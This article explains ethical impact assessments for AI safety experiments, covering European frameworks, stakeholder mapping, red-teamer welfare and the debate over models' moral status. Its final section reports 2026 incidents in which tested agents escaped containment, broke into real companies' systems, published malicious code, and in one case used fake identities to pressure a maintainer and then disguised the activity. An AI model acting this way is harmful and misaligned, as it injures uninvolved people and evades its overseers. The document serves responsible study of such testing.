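# Ethical impact assessments for AI safety experiments

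## What an ethical impact assessment of an AI experiment is

An ethical impact assessment of an AI experiment is a written account of whom the experiment may harm or benefit, how, and what the researchers will do about it. The researchers write it before the experiment starts, a reviewer from outside the project examines it, and the researchers revise it as the work proceeds. The method comes from European research policy, where it was developed with fields such as genetics and synthetic biology in mind. Its use for laboratory tests of AI systems is recent and far less settled.

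An AI safety experiment, or "test" for short, is a study of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to people. It takes place before the system goes into ordinary use, or separately from that use. Either the developer or an outside evaluator (an organisation that tests a model it did not develop) may run it. Many tests raise few ethical concerns, such as those in which a model answers a few thousand multiple-choice questions and a program counts the correct answers. Four kinds of test that raise more concerns better illustrate why someone would want an assessment.

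### Four experiments

One kind of experiment is a capability test with the safeguards off. Safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a developer adds to a released model so that it refuses, for instance, to write malicious code. They make it harder to find out what the underlying model could do. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this kind of test a "maximal capability evaluation". The testers look for the upper limit of a harmful capability before the safeguards are added, and they may retrain the model, rework the prompts or give it extra tools to reach that limit. In a typical case, they might put the model on a closed network of practice machines and have it try a few hundred times to break into one of them. Each attempt at a task is called a run.

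In a red-teaming exercise, people, often specialists, imitate a particular kind of adversary to find flaws in a model or a way around its safeguards. The exercise is good at finding risks that nobody had listed, which researchers can then measure more systematically. It can also leave the team with a set of working attacks.

An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance at a task, usually by comparing them with a control group. In a biology example from the Frontier Model Forum, one group has a frontier model, the other has only web search, and both try to complete steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups indicates how much risk the model adds. Such a study has human participants, and it may make some of them better at something dangerous.

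In the last kind of experiment, researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can test a method for detecting bad behaviour or learn where such behaviour comes from. For *DANGERLENS* (2026), researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests as part of a study of how auditors might detect hazardous concepts inside a model. Such experiments leave behind saved copies of a hazardous model and the full text of its harmful answers. The researchers therefore call for access controls, logging, retention procedures and institutional review wherever such material is stored. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) makes a similar case from a much more speculative starting point. It proposes experiments on models first trained towards harmful goals, warns that such models may deceive and could do damage if released, and recommends containing them and keeping them out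 of deployment.

All four can hurt someone before any product exists. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* that discussion of ethics in machine learning has mostly covered the harms of released systems and overlooked the harms of evaluating them. Their example is Tesla, which was widely criticised over crashes while it tested autonomous driving on public roads in California. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) makes the problem worse because it can change its approach during a run. Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that ordinary software doesn't normally change its strategy to score better after failing a test. An agent can plan again, try another tool or look for a route that nobody foresaw, which may take it outside the test environment. This can harm organisations that don't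 train, evaluate or host the model, as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 showed.

A test can also do harm without an accident, by giving a wrong result that people then act on. The result may be a false alarm, where a safe system is judged dangerous, or a missed danger, where a dangerous system is judged safe.

### What an assessment is not

The fullest formal definition is in *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (CWA 17145-2, 2017), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It defines ethical impact assessment as a process of judging the ethical impacts of research and innovation "activities, outcomes and technologies". The process includes recommending ways to reduce the ethical risks and increase the benefits, typically in consultation with the people concerned. For an AI experiment, "activities" and "outcomes" cover both running the test and using its result.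 An assessment that only lists concerns doesn't meet the definition, because it must also recommend how to address them.

Many AI papers carry an ethics statement, but this is not the same as an ethical impact assessment. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), which offers 104 tasks for testing whether agents will do harmful things on a computer, has a fairly typical statement. In a few short paragraphs, the researchers report that they reviewed every task by hand, ran everything in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), used no private data and released the tasks with guidelines asking people to use them only for safety research. The statement describes precautions after the fact and leaves out who checked the sandboxes, what would have happened if one had leaked, and who could have refused the project. The guidelines are also only a request, because the team chose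 a licence, Apache 2.0, that allows use for any purpose.

Conferences have tried to make such statements more useful, with modest success. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and a year later it relaxed the requirement to a checklist item. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025) reviews this history and cites a study that found the quality of the 2020 statements "spotty at best". This is roughly what one should expect, because researchers write the statements at submission, when the experiment is over and they can no longer change it.

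Engineers use a security checklist to confirm that the controls around a test work, for example that the test environment has no route to the public internet and contains no real passwords. An ethical impact assessment needs those answers too, but its first question is whether anyone should run the test at all. Perfect containment doesn't protect a participant in an uplift study who didn't understand what she agreed to, or the public if a dangerous model passes a faulty test. A checklist can also miss security problems because, as Lu notes, a successful check confirms only the conditions that somebody checked.

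A project must obey the law whatever its ethical impact assessment concludes. CEN states that EU regulations on research, including those on clinical trials, medical devices and personal data, take precedence over its own document. CEN also observes that research can have ethical impacts even when researchers follow their professional codes, and the same seems true when they follow the law. For example, an uplift study can handle its participants' data lawfully and still teach them something they shouldn't know. The European Commission counts legal compliance as part of ethics, so some assessments will include a legal chapter.

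An ethical impact assessment also does not replace two other kinds of review. A research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) reviews research on people before it starts. In a deployment risk review, a developer decides whether to put a system into use and with which safeguards.

### Where the method comes from

CWA 17145-2 grew out of SATORI, a research project with European Commission funding whose purpose was a common European framework for the ethical assessment of research. CORDIS's *Periodic Report Summary 3*, from the EU's database of research projects, gives its dates as January 2014 to September 2017 and its size as 17 partners from 13 countries. The agreement appeared in June 2017, and a standards catalogue lists it, as CEN's *Ethical impact assessment framework for research and innovation*, with a confirmation date of 28 June 2023. It has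 six steps:

1. Threshold analysis. While writing the proposal, someone answers nine questions, on matters such as public safety, personal data and misuse, with a score from 1 to 5. If this turns up no ethical issue, an independent body reviews the finding.
2. Plan. The project sets the scale, team, budget and review criteria of the assessment. CEN suggests 1 to 10 per cent of the project's budget, with a ceiling of 20. An independent body accepts the plan, asks for changes or rejects it.
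3. Identification. The team looks for possible impacts in the short, medium and long term, through literature, forecasting methods and consultation.
4. Evaluation. It judges how important and how likely each impact is, and where values conflict.
5. Remedial action. It changes the design of the project and addresses recommendations to whoever can carry them out.
6. Review and audit. An assessor sets milestones at the start, checks on them during the work and reviews the whole process at the end.

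The order carries over easily to an AI experiment, but some of the details don't. CEN bases the scale of an assessment on both the number of ethically significant uses and their severity. A small assessment is for one or two uses with a mild risk, and a large one is for five or more with a serious risk. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has perhaps one such use, with a severity of 5, so under this rule it is too severe for a small assessment and has too few uses for a large one. CEN also uses a single score for likelihood "and/or" severity, so different assessors could give an unlikely catastrophe a 1 or a 5. For AI experiments it would be wiser to score the two separately and base the scale of the assessment on the worst plausible harm.

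A bigger difficulty is that CEN, in an annex, gives harms that occur during research less weight in the threshold analysis, on the grounds that conventional ethics review usually deals with them already. That is reasonable for a drug trial. But an escaped AI agent can harm people who never enrolled in the experiment, and a committee that looks after participants may not consider them. Anyone who adopts the CEN procedure for AI experiments should restore that weight.

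Two later instruments deal specifically with AI, and both are for systems intended for deployment. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, gives public-sector teams a template for a "stakeholder impact assessment". The team completes the assessment when it formulates the problem, revisits it after training and testing the model but before launch, and reassesses it at intervals once the system is live. It writes a dated entry each time. These entries are the useful part for experimenters, because they show what the team believed at each point and when it changed its mind.

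UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for government officials who buy AI systems, though UNESCO says developers can use it too. The first part contains scoping questions about what the system is for, whether AI is a proportionate means to that end, who holds which role, and how affected people will have a say. The second part covers procedural safeguards and likely effects, with questions for each principle in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. Officials are expected to revisit and update the assessment regularly after deployment. Very little of it concerns what might happen while a laboratory is testing the model.

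The closest thing to a form for AI researchers is the template that Deng and colleagues developed with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment. It has 16 questions in four sections: the project's background, its intended uses, its potential impact and plans for mitigation. Fifteen interns who tried it took 81 minutes on average, which somewhat weakens the complaint that assessments take up research time. But the template covers only about half of what an AI experiment needs, because it deals with what society may do with the research later and explicitly leaves out risks to human subjects.

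### Whether a standard exists

As of late 2026, no recognised standard for the ethical impact assessment of laboratory AI evaluations has been found. One may exist, so anyone drafting an assessment should check again, starting with the catalogue of the international standards body ISO. CWA 17145-2 is not such a standard, because it isn't about AI and, according to its cover note, can in no way count as an official CEN standard.

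Official guidance exists on related matters. Lu lists joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and guidance from Australia's signals directorate on securing AI testing environments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the quality of tests. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers evaluations in which software grades the model's answers, and excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how models tend to behave, and human uplift studies. Of the four experiments above, only the capability test could fall within its scope, and only if it avoided the excluded methods. The document has headings on objectives, protocols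 and code, but none on harm to people.

### The questions to answer

A writer therefore has to put the assessment together from several places. A complete one answers ten questions:

- Purpose: what decision will the result inform?
- Scope: which targets, people, systems and actions may the experiment touch?
- Affected parties: whose interests may the experiment or its result change, whether or not they take part?
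- Harms of running the test: what could happen to each of them during the work, or through what it leaves behind?
- Harms of a wrong result: who pays for a false alarm, and who for a missed danger?
- Alternatives: would a safer test, or no test, serve the purpose well enough?
- Responsibilities: who answers for the experiment, who can refuse it, and who can halt it?
- Records: could an outsider reconstruct what the reviewer approved, what ran, what happened and who decided?
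- Conditions for stopping: which events end a run, or the whole experiment, without further debate?
- Disclosure: who will learn of the results and of any accident, and when?

The question on responsibilities covers three roles. The principal investigator is the named person accountable for the experiment's design and conduct. The reviewer is a person or panel outside the project team that can approve, change or refuse the experiment. The third role belongs to whoever holds stop authority, the power to halt the experiment at once without the team's consent. The audit trail is the set of records required under the eighth question.

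Some of these questions have more support than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already officially advises stating the purpose before the test begins. The questions about affected parties and responsibilities have precedents in the instruments for systems in use. Lu has published a proposal for stopping conditions, under which an AI test would end when something threatens containment or when the test reaches limits agreed beforehand. Outside review has a precedent in CEN's procedure, and *A testable framework for AI alignment* gives a reason for it: investigators who decide how much risk a result requires also want their hypothesis to succeed. The question about wrong results is mostly an inference. The closest source is a prompt from Deng and colleagues about how undisclosed limitations can lead others to misuse a finding.

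The instruments differ on disclosure. CEN keeps the outcome of the plan's review confidential, UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed assessment, and Leslie wants it public before launch. None was written for assessments that might describe a working attack. For an AI experiment, it is probably sensible to publish the reasoning and the names of those responsible, and to show the hazardous details only to the reviewer.

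## Who can be harmed by a laboratory test

A team can't weigh a harm to someone it hasn't thought of, so it has to identify who could be affected before it assesses the harms. The usual method is stakeholder mapping, in which the team lists everyone the test could affect and records how each is connected to it. Some entries are obvious, such as the participants in an uplift study, but the team finds others only by imagining the test going wrong. The tested model belongs on the list only if one accepts a disputed argument.

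### How to draw the map

The team starts by listing every person and system that the test affects if all goes to plan: the people taking part, the machines, the sources of the data and the readers of the results. It then considers what could happen if each barrier around the test failed. For example, it asks whose systems the agent could access if it reached the public internet, and who could use the transcripts, and against whom, if they leaked.

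Each party then gets four entries. Interest is what the party stands to lose or gain. Exposure is how the test reaches them and how often. Consent is what they agreed to, if anything, and what they knew at the time. Ability to object is whether they could complain or withdraw in time to make a difference.

Finally, the team picks out the parties who can't object and names someone to speak for each of them. This should be a person who gains nothing if the test goes ahead, and the map should record what that person asked for and what the team did about it. For a capability test in which an agent tries to break into practice machines, a first draft might look like this:

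| Party | Interest | Exposure | Consent | Can they object? | Who speaks for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who read the transcripts | Health, decent working conditions | Every working day of the test | Through their job | Yes, perhaps at some cost | Themselves, and a welfare contact outside the team |
| People whose records are on the practice machines | Privacy | Every run, and any leak | None | No, because they don't know | A data protection officer |
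| Owners of outside systems | Systems that work and stay private | Only if containment fails | None | Only after the damage | A security specialist from outside the team |
| Volunteers who maintain public software | Time, trust, reputation | Only if the agent can send messages or code | None | Only after the contact | Someone who does similar work |
| The public | Safety from the attacks that the test turns up | Only if methods or model copies spread | None | No | The reviewer |
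| The tested model (disputed) | Unknown | Every run | None | Disputed | Disputed |

These columns are adapted from related fields and are not established practice. The nearest precedent is a template by Deng and colleagues, which prompts researchers to consider individuals the work affects directly or indirectly, marginalised groups, companies, industries, governments and civil society. One of its test users found it hard to jump between the sections on people and on harms, and asked for a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each consideration.

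Imagining how an experiment could fail matters because researchers tend to consider too few of the people it could harm. Many of the industry researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed thought about existing customers and intended users but neglected everyone else. All but two of the 25 also confused protecting research participants with considering the research's possible effects on society. A team that does this will overlook people who could be harmed outside the laboratory.

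The consent column can mislead too, since people may agree to take part without having any say. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They ask whether the public in such exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used", and note that participants can evaluate only systems that companies have already built. A volunteer at such an event might be both, in which case the map should list her twice.

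### Whether a template helps

Deng and colleagues provide some evidence on what an impact assessment form can do. They built a prototype from earlier research and existing impact assessments, including Microsoft's and the Canadian government's, and took it through seven versions in the summer of 2023. Twenty-five researchers from 12 companies each brought a paper of their own and considered how they would answer the form's questions for it. Experts in impact assessment criticised the later drafts. Interns at one large American technology company then used the seventh version for a week on projects still under way.

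On a scale of 1 to 5, the interns rated the assessment 4.40 for identifying people the research might affect, but only 3.67 for help in preparing mitigations. One intern, who was building a tool for blind people, had assumed the tool could have no negative impact. While filling in the form, the intern found some unintended consequences and planned to change the design. Another intern thought about job candidates from minorities for the first time.

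These are the users' own impressions, however. The researchers chose not to analyse the completed forms because that would have revealed unpublished projects. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the interns missed anyone important. Interns may also feel freer than permanent staff to name a problem. One junior researcher in the interviews had kept quiet about possible misuse of a face-swapping algorithm to avoid spoiling an excited manager's mood.

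Deng and colleagues applied the template to their own work and warned that users may wrongly believe they have found every possible harm. Users may also complete the form and then not act on it, and a company may use it for show. The template can also burden researchers and, if the procedure is badly designed, restrict their freedom. The interns' answers support the concern about burden, since all 15 would recommend the template to others but eight were neutral or negative about using it again themselves. One remedy is for employers to count the work in job descriptions and performance reviews. Another is for managers to read the assessments, as one expert had seen their quality improve drastically once researchers knew this would happen. An easy way to reduce false confidence would be to leave a few empty rows in the map for the reviewer to fill.

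### Participants in a study

There is better evidence about how researchers report their treatment of participants than about how often participants are harmed. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, estimated that roughly 9 per cent of recent papers at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, collected original data from people. Of those papers, about 26 per cent reported independent ethics review, 18 per cent reported consent and 25 per cent reported payment. The rate for ethics review was 54 per cent at NeurIPS and 10 per cent at AAAI.

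A language model did the counting, and McKee describes the exercise as exploratory. A paper may also leave out consent even though every participant gave it. The figures therefore don't reliably indicate how many people were harmed, but they do show that readers often can't find out whether anyone protected the participants.

Participants may not feel free to object to a test, even though they know about it and can usually walk away. According to McKee, companies that study advanced models may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and even an agreement that allows people to report harm can frighten them into silence if it is written like a commercial contract. They may fear a lawsuit or losing their payment. The entry under "ability to object" should therefore describe what a participant would believe she was free to say. One plain sentence in the study materials naming someone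 she may tell about any harm would help. The research ethics committee handles the rules on informed consent.

### Red-teamers and annotators

Harm to red-teamers is better documented. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers report guilt, nightmares, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant watchfulness and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The paper attributes these effects to the nature of the work. To find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to write as a white supremacist would, get the model to produce the text, document it and start again. Unlike content moderators, who review material made by others, red-teamers help to make it. In one of the interview studies the paper cites, people who were better at red-teaming felt worse about themselves.

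However, Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's red-teamers felt positively about the tasks when the company measured their well-being. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that little empirical research exists on the psychological effects of the work. Interviews can establish that some people suffer but not how many, and a company's survey of its own testers isn't conclusive either.

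Red-teamers may find a session stressful even though they know they are talking to software. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants knew the learner wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though to a lesser degree when she communicated only by text. This makes the reports from red-teamers more believable, but it doesn't show lasting injury, since stress during a laboratory session can pass quickly.

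There is more research on content moderators. In the survey *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators who saw distressing material every day had more psychological distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less often, though their general well-being was not significantly different. The researchers describe a dose–response effect, but moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored almost the same as those with less. A survey can't prove that the exposure caused the distress, and the results may not carry over to red-teaming. Still, a sensible first precaution is a rota under which nobody handles the worst material every day.

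Pendse and colleagues propose other safeguards by analogy with professions that do similar work. Actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something to separate themselves from the character, and they talk over the experience with others. A red-teamer who works from home could keep a separate computer profile for the hostile persona and close it at the end of the day. Managers could vary the assignments, as some social-work managers vary caseloads, and employ current or former red-teamers to notice colleagues in trouble. Confidentiality agreements generally cover the vulnerabilities a team finds, but may leave its members free to discuss how the work felt. In its account of its external red-teaming, OpenAI also recognises the need for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. These measures look cheap and reasonable, though the argument for them rests mostly on the analogy.

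Annotators, who label or grade examples for pay, often see the same material with less protection. Researchers disagree about whether they count as research participants. According to McKee, the Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes them from human subjects in its checklist, while other researchers call their contribution "participation as work" and think it creates duties towards them. They belong on a list of affected parties either way, because someone who reads threats and descriptions of abuse all day has an interest at stake.

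### People who may never hear of the test

Test material may contain real emails, medical notes or photographs. The people in them have an interest in privacy, and usually nobody has asked them about this use. Invented records remove the problem for many tests, including most attempts to break into practice machines. They are less useful for testing how a system treats real groups of people. McKee describes a dilemma in work on fairness, where researchers need data from members of a marginalised group to find out whether a system treats the group fairly, but collecting the data puts those members' privacy and safety at risk. These people also may not benefit. Developers have sought images from racial minorities to reduce bias, and the improved systems can then be used for predictive policing that harms the same communities.

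Owners of outside systems are at risk only because containment can fail, as the incident at Hugging Face showed. They may be companies with security staff or individuals with none. An agent with email or a software account can also reach volunteers, such as the open-source maintainer whom an agent targeted in a British test. A volunteer may lose a few evenings, or other people's trust in software she has maintained for years. Neither group can consent beforehand, because the team doesn't know which of them an agent would find. The team can at least list the categories of people an agent could reach, remove the routes to them, and decide in advance who will phone the owner if something escapes containment.

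The largest group is the people whom a hazardous result, such as a working attack or a corrected laboratory protocol, could endanger if it spread. None of them will be in the building, and most can't be named. Ordinary reviews easily miss them for this reason and because, as Deng and colleagues explain, institutional review boards deliberately don't consider the dangers that findings may pose to society, and are often legally required not to.

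Researchers can also persuade themselves to leave out the people who could be harmed if their work were misused. A computational biologist told Deng and colleagues that there was little need to worry about his or her work contributing to biological weapons, because such weapons are hard to build and the government would notice. That may be true of most projects, but an uplift study tests whether a model makes such weapons easier to build, so the team can't assume the answer when it identifies who could be harmed. The team should list the hazardous things the test will produce and, for each one, the people who could misuse it and those who would suffer.

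### The argument for including the tested model

A moral patient is an entity that matters morally in its own right and for its own sake, as *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) defines it. Most people think that almost all humans and many animals are moral patients. The argument for adding the tested model to the map has three premises:

1. The model may be a moral patient.
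2. If it is, the test may harm it.
3. Some precautions against that harm are cheap.

The conclusion that the team should take those precautions also depends on the assumption that avoiding a possible serious wrong justifies a small burden. Most people accept this assumption in other areas of life.

Most of the controversy concerns moral status. In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Gary Comstock compares Anthropic's model Claude with animals such as dogs and cows. He lists five capacities of these animals' minds: a unified perspective, a short span of memory and anticipation, concepts, causal reasoning, and sentience, which is the capacity to feel pleasure, pain and basic emotions. He thinks Claude has the first four but not sentience. He argues that feelings, as far as anyone knows, are chemical processes by which a living body keeps itself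 alive. Claude has no such body, so its pain would have nothing to signal. He concludes that Claude doesn't need a review board's protection because it can't feel.

Comstock raises an objection to his own view. Evolution has produced eyes and wings several times by separate routes, so perhaps sentience could also arise by another route, in silicon. He replies that eyes gather information about the outside world, which many mechanisms can do, whereas feelings convey the condition of a body that can die. His reply is serious, but it assumes that only a living body can have something at stake. He calls his view "a considered hunch rather than a proof". A hunch doesn't refute the precautionary argument, which requires only some real chance that the hunch is mistaken.

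*What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* suggests that an entity may have welfare without being sentient, merely because it is well described as having preferences. On that view, showing that Claude can't feel pain doesn't show that it can't be harmed. The paper nevertheless describes current models as unlikely to be moral patients.

In the survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 230 AI researchers were asked to assume they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. About 57 per cent agreed that such a system should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment, and about 19 per cent disagreed. Whether today's models have subjective experience is disputed, so the result gives little guidance on how people should treat them.

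It is hard to know what harms a model. *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* lists some possibilities: deceiving the model, manipulating its internal states, putting it in distressing situations, leaving it stuck in a loop, or tricking it into complying with harmful requests. One might see training as interference with a model or, as *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* suggests, as something more like a child's education. A model that writes that it is suffering may be imitating the human writing it learned from. If nobody can tell what hurts a model, a precaution could be useless or even make things worse.

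The premise that precautions impose little burden is the easiest to defend, provided the precautions are modest. *The Pain Axis* (2026) studied pain in language models by altering their internal activity (steering) and disabling parts of it (ablation). The researchers committed to using, when possible, the weakest steering that produced a measurable response. They also avoided needlessly extreme scenarios, used as few test items as the statistics allowed, and recorded runs and errors to avoid repeating them. Most of this is good experimental practice and would be worth doing even if the models felt nothing.

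### What an IRB for models would involve

*What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* asks which protections for human subjects could carry over to models, and finds that several of them would be expensive. It doesn't advocate immediate adoption and would accept a voluntary policy inside a company.

Consent and withdrawal are the most expensive. A scheming model, meaning one that hides its real aims, has the strongest reason to refuse the tests that would expose it. It could say that an experiment felt terrible in a way it couldn't explain, and nobody could check. The author considers four compromises:

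- A refusal budget lets the model turn down a small share of experiments, say 1 per cent. This works if a few experiments account for most of the harm to the model and no small group of experiments is vital for safety. The author doesn't know whether either is true.
- With a refusal threshold, researchers interview many instances (separate running copies) and let all of them opt out if more than a set proportion refuse. Scheming instances might coordinate their refusals.
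- Refusal sampling means asking instances until enough of them agree. Researchers recruit people in much the same way, but here a "yes" may reflect only the randomness with which a model generates text.
- In a package deal, the model agrees to all experiments or probably doesn't go into use. The author likens this to a condition of employment, but a model can't look for another job.

Full honesty also limits what researchers can learn, because a model told that it is being tested may behave well for that reason. The author therefore rejects a general ban on deception in favour of a narrower rule that researchers shouldn't offer a model a deal they don't intend to keep. The reason, which doesn't depend on models having feelings, is that developers may one day want to bargain with a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with theirs, and it will have little reason to trust them if earlier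 offers were false.

Debriefing, in which researchers explain a deception to the subject afterwards, might be worth doing when it takes little effort. The author suggests telling the model during the same conversation that the bad outcome won't happen, though this adds little if the conversation is about to end. *The Pain Axis* reports a decision not to restart conversations for this purpose, because doing so would expose new instances to the same potentially harmful material for an uncertain benefit. These positions are compatible, since it can be reasonable to add a sentence at the end of a run but unreasonable to start a second run only to apologise for the first.

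Monitoring seems more promising. Software would look for signs of distress or a wish to leave, and alert a person when these passed a threshold. The author would have someone outside the experiment team do the monitoring, since a laboratory has an incentive to ignore whatever interferes with its plans. A model's words may still be a poor guide to its welfare, but an alert would at least give a person the chance to investigate.

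It is unclear who should speak for the model. *Seeking feedback and collaborators for an AI welfare project* proposes a panel of AI models from several lineages to review evaluations for welfare concerns. Its author, a public health physician with long experience of research on people, says that no ethical review process exists for what evaluations do to models. The panel is still a proposal and is seeking funding. If its models resemble the tested one, they may also share the fault that the test is meant to detect.

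### The cost of a mistake either way

Wrongly treating a model as a moral patient can harm people. Researchers may weaken or abandon a test that would have found a danger, and a scheming model may become able to block tests of itself. Reviewers also have limited time, so considering distress that a model doesn't feel leaves them less time to address harm to people, such as red-teamers' nightmares.

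If a team wrongly denies that a model is a moral patient, the harm falls on the model and may be repeated many times, since one experiment can involve thousands of runs. The mistake could also go unnoticed for a long time. The IRB system in the United States grew out of serious abuses of human subjects, and *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* warns that evidence of harm to models may never be as convincing.

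One objection is that experiments are a side issue even then, because far more copies of a model run in ordinary use than in a laboratory. The IRB-like proposal accepts much of this, but answers that experimental policies may be easier to change and that laboratories can spend less on the problem if it matters less. Comstock raises a different doubt, that review boards exist to protect the vulnerable, whereas sentient AI systems would probably surpass us. This seems hasty, since even a very capable model is vulnerable while researchers can rewrite its internal states at will.

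Avoiding unnecessary runs takes little effort and could prevent considerable suffering if the tested model can feel. Giving the model a right to refuse, however, could lead to human deaths if it blocked the wrong test. On present evidence, the map should list the model as a disputed party, and the team should take the easy precautions. The model should have no power to refuse a safety test, and its possible interests shouldn't reduce the protection of any person on the map.

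## Tests in 2026 that reached people outside the laboratory

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against people or companies with no part in the test. All three were measuring how well models can attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards switched off. Each relied on a belief that proved false. The British institute thought open internet access was an acceptable risk, Anthropic thought its models had no internet access, and OpenAI thought its barriers would hold.

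### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' models for the British government. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this test was meant to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must complete a task, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have it too.

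AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the agents to leave strangers alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed that instruction.

Agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of the 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 separate out-of-scope actions. Seventeen came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier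 activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. That finding is reasonable if harm means a damaged system, but a maintainer who had never agreed to take part in a test had to deal with a deception by invented people. An assessment should count that as a harm, even if a small one. AISI also concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

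The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had set up live monitoring for this test. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of being alerted.

AISI published its account on 4 August. It had already told GitHub, which hosts the project, and the two had worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted and to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. At that point it was resuming most of its evaluations.

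### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic uses "capture-the-flag" exercises to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information, called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, provides the test environment for some exercises.

In the exercises that went wrong, the instructions stated that the environment was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. The machines did have internet access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the machines were connected.

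Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Four of the six involved an older model, Opus 4.7, and a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued.

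In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the target was real.

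The figure of three organisations therefore undercounts the affected parties. It includes those whose infrastructure a model entered, but omits both anyone else whose system ran the package and the owners of the thousands of targets that the research model only scanned. An assessment should list these people too, because their systems were also exposed to a test they did not know about.

The earliest incidents date from April, but nobody noticed any of them at the time. Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. It contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the activity.

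Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach the third organisation. It described them then as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, which let them explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A company-wide security effort that began in April had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

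### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it needed the results to design safeguards. Two models were responsible for what followed: GPT-5.6 Sol and, to a much greater extent, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI assumed that the test environment would isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in another company's software.

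The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first disclosure that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. The agents did all this with login details that individual users had left exposed online, so those users should also count as affected parties.

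Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI investigated its agents only after an internal alert on 19 July. On 20 July it connected them to the attack and informed Hugging Face. It made the connection public on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August.

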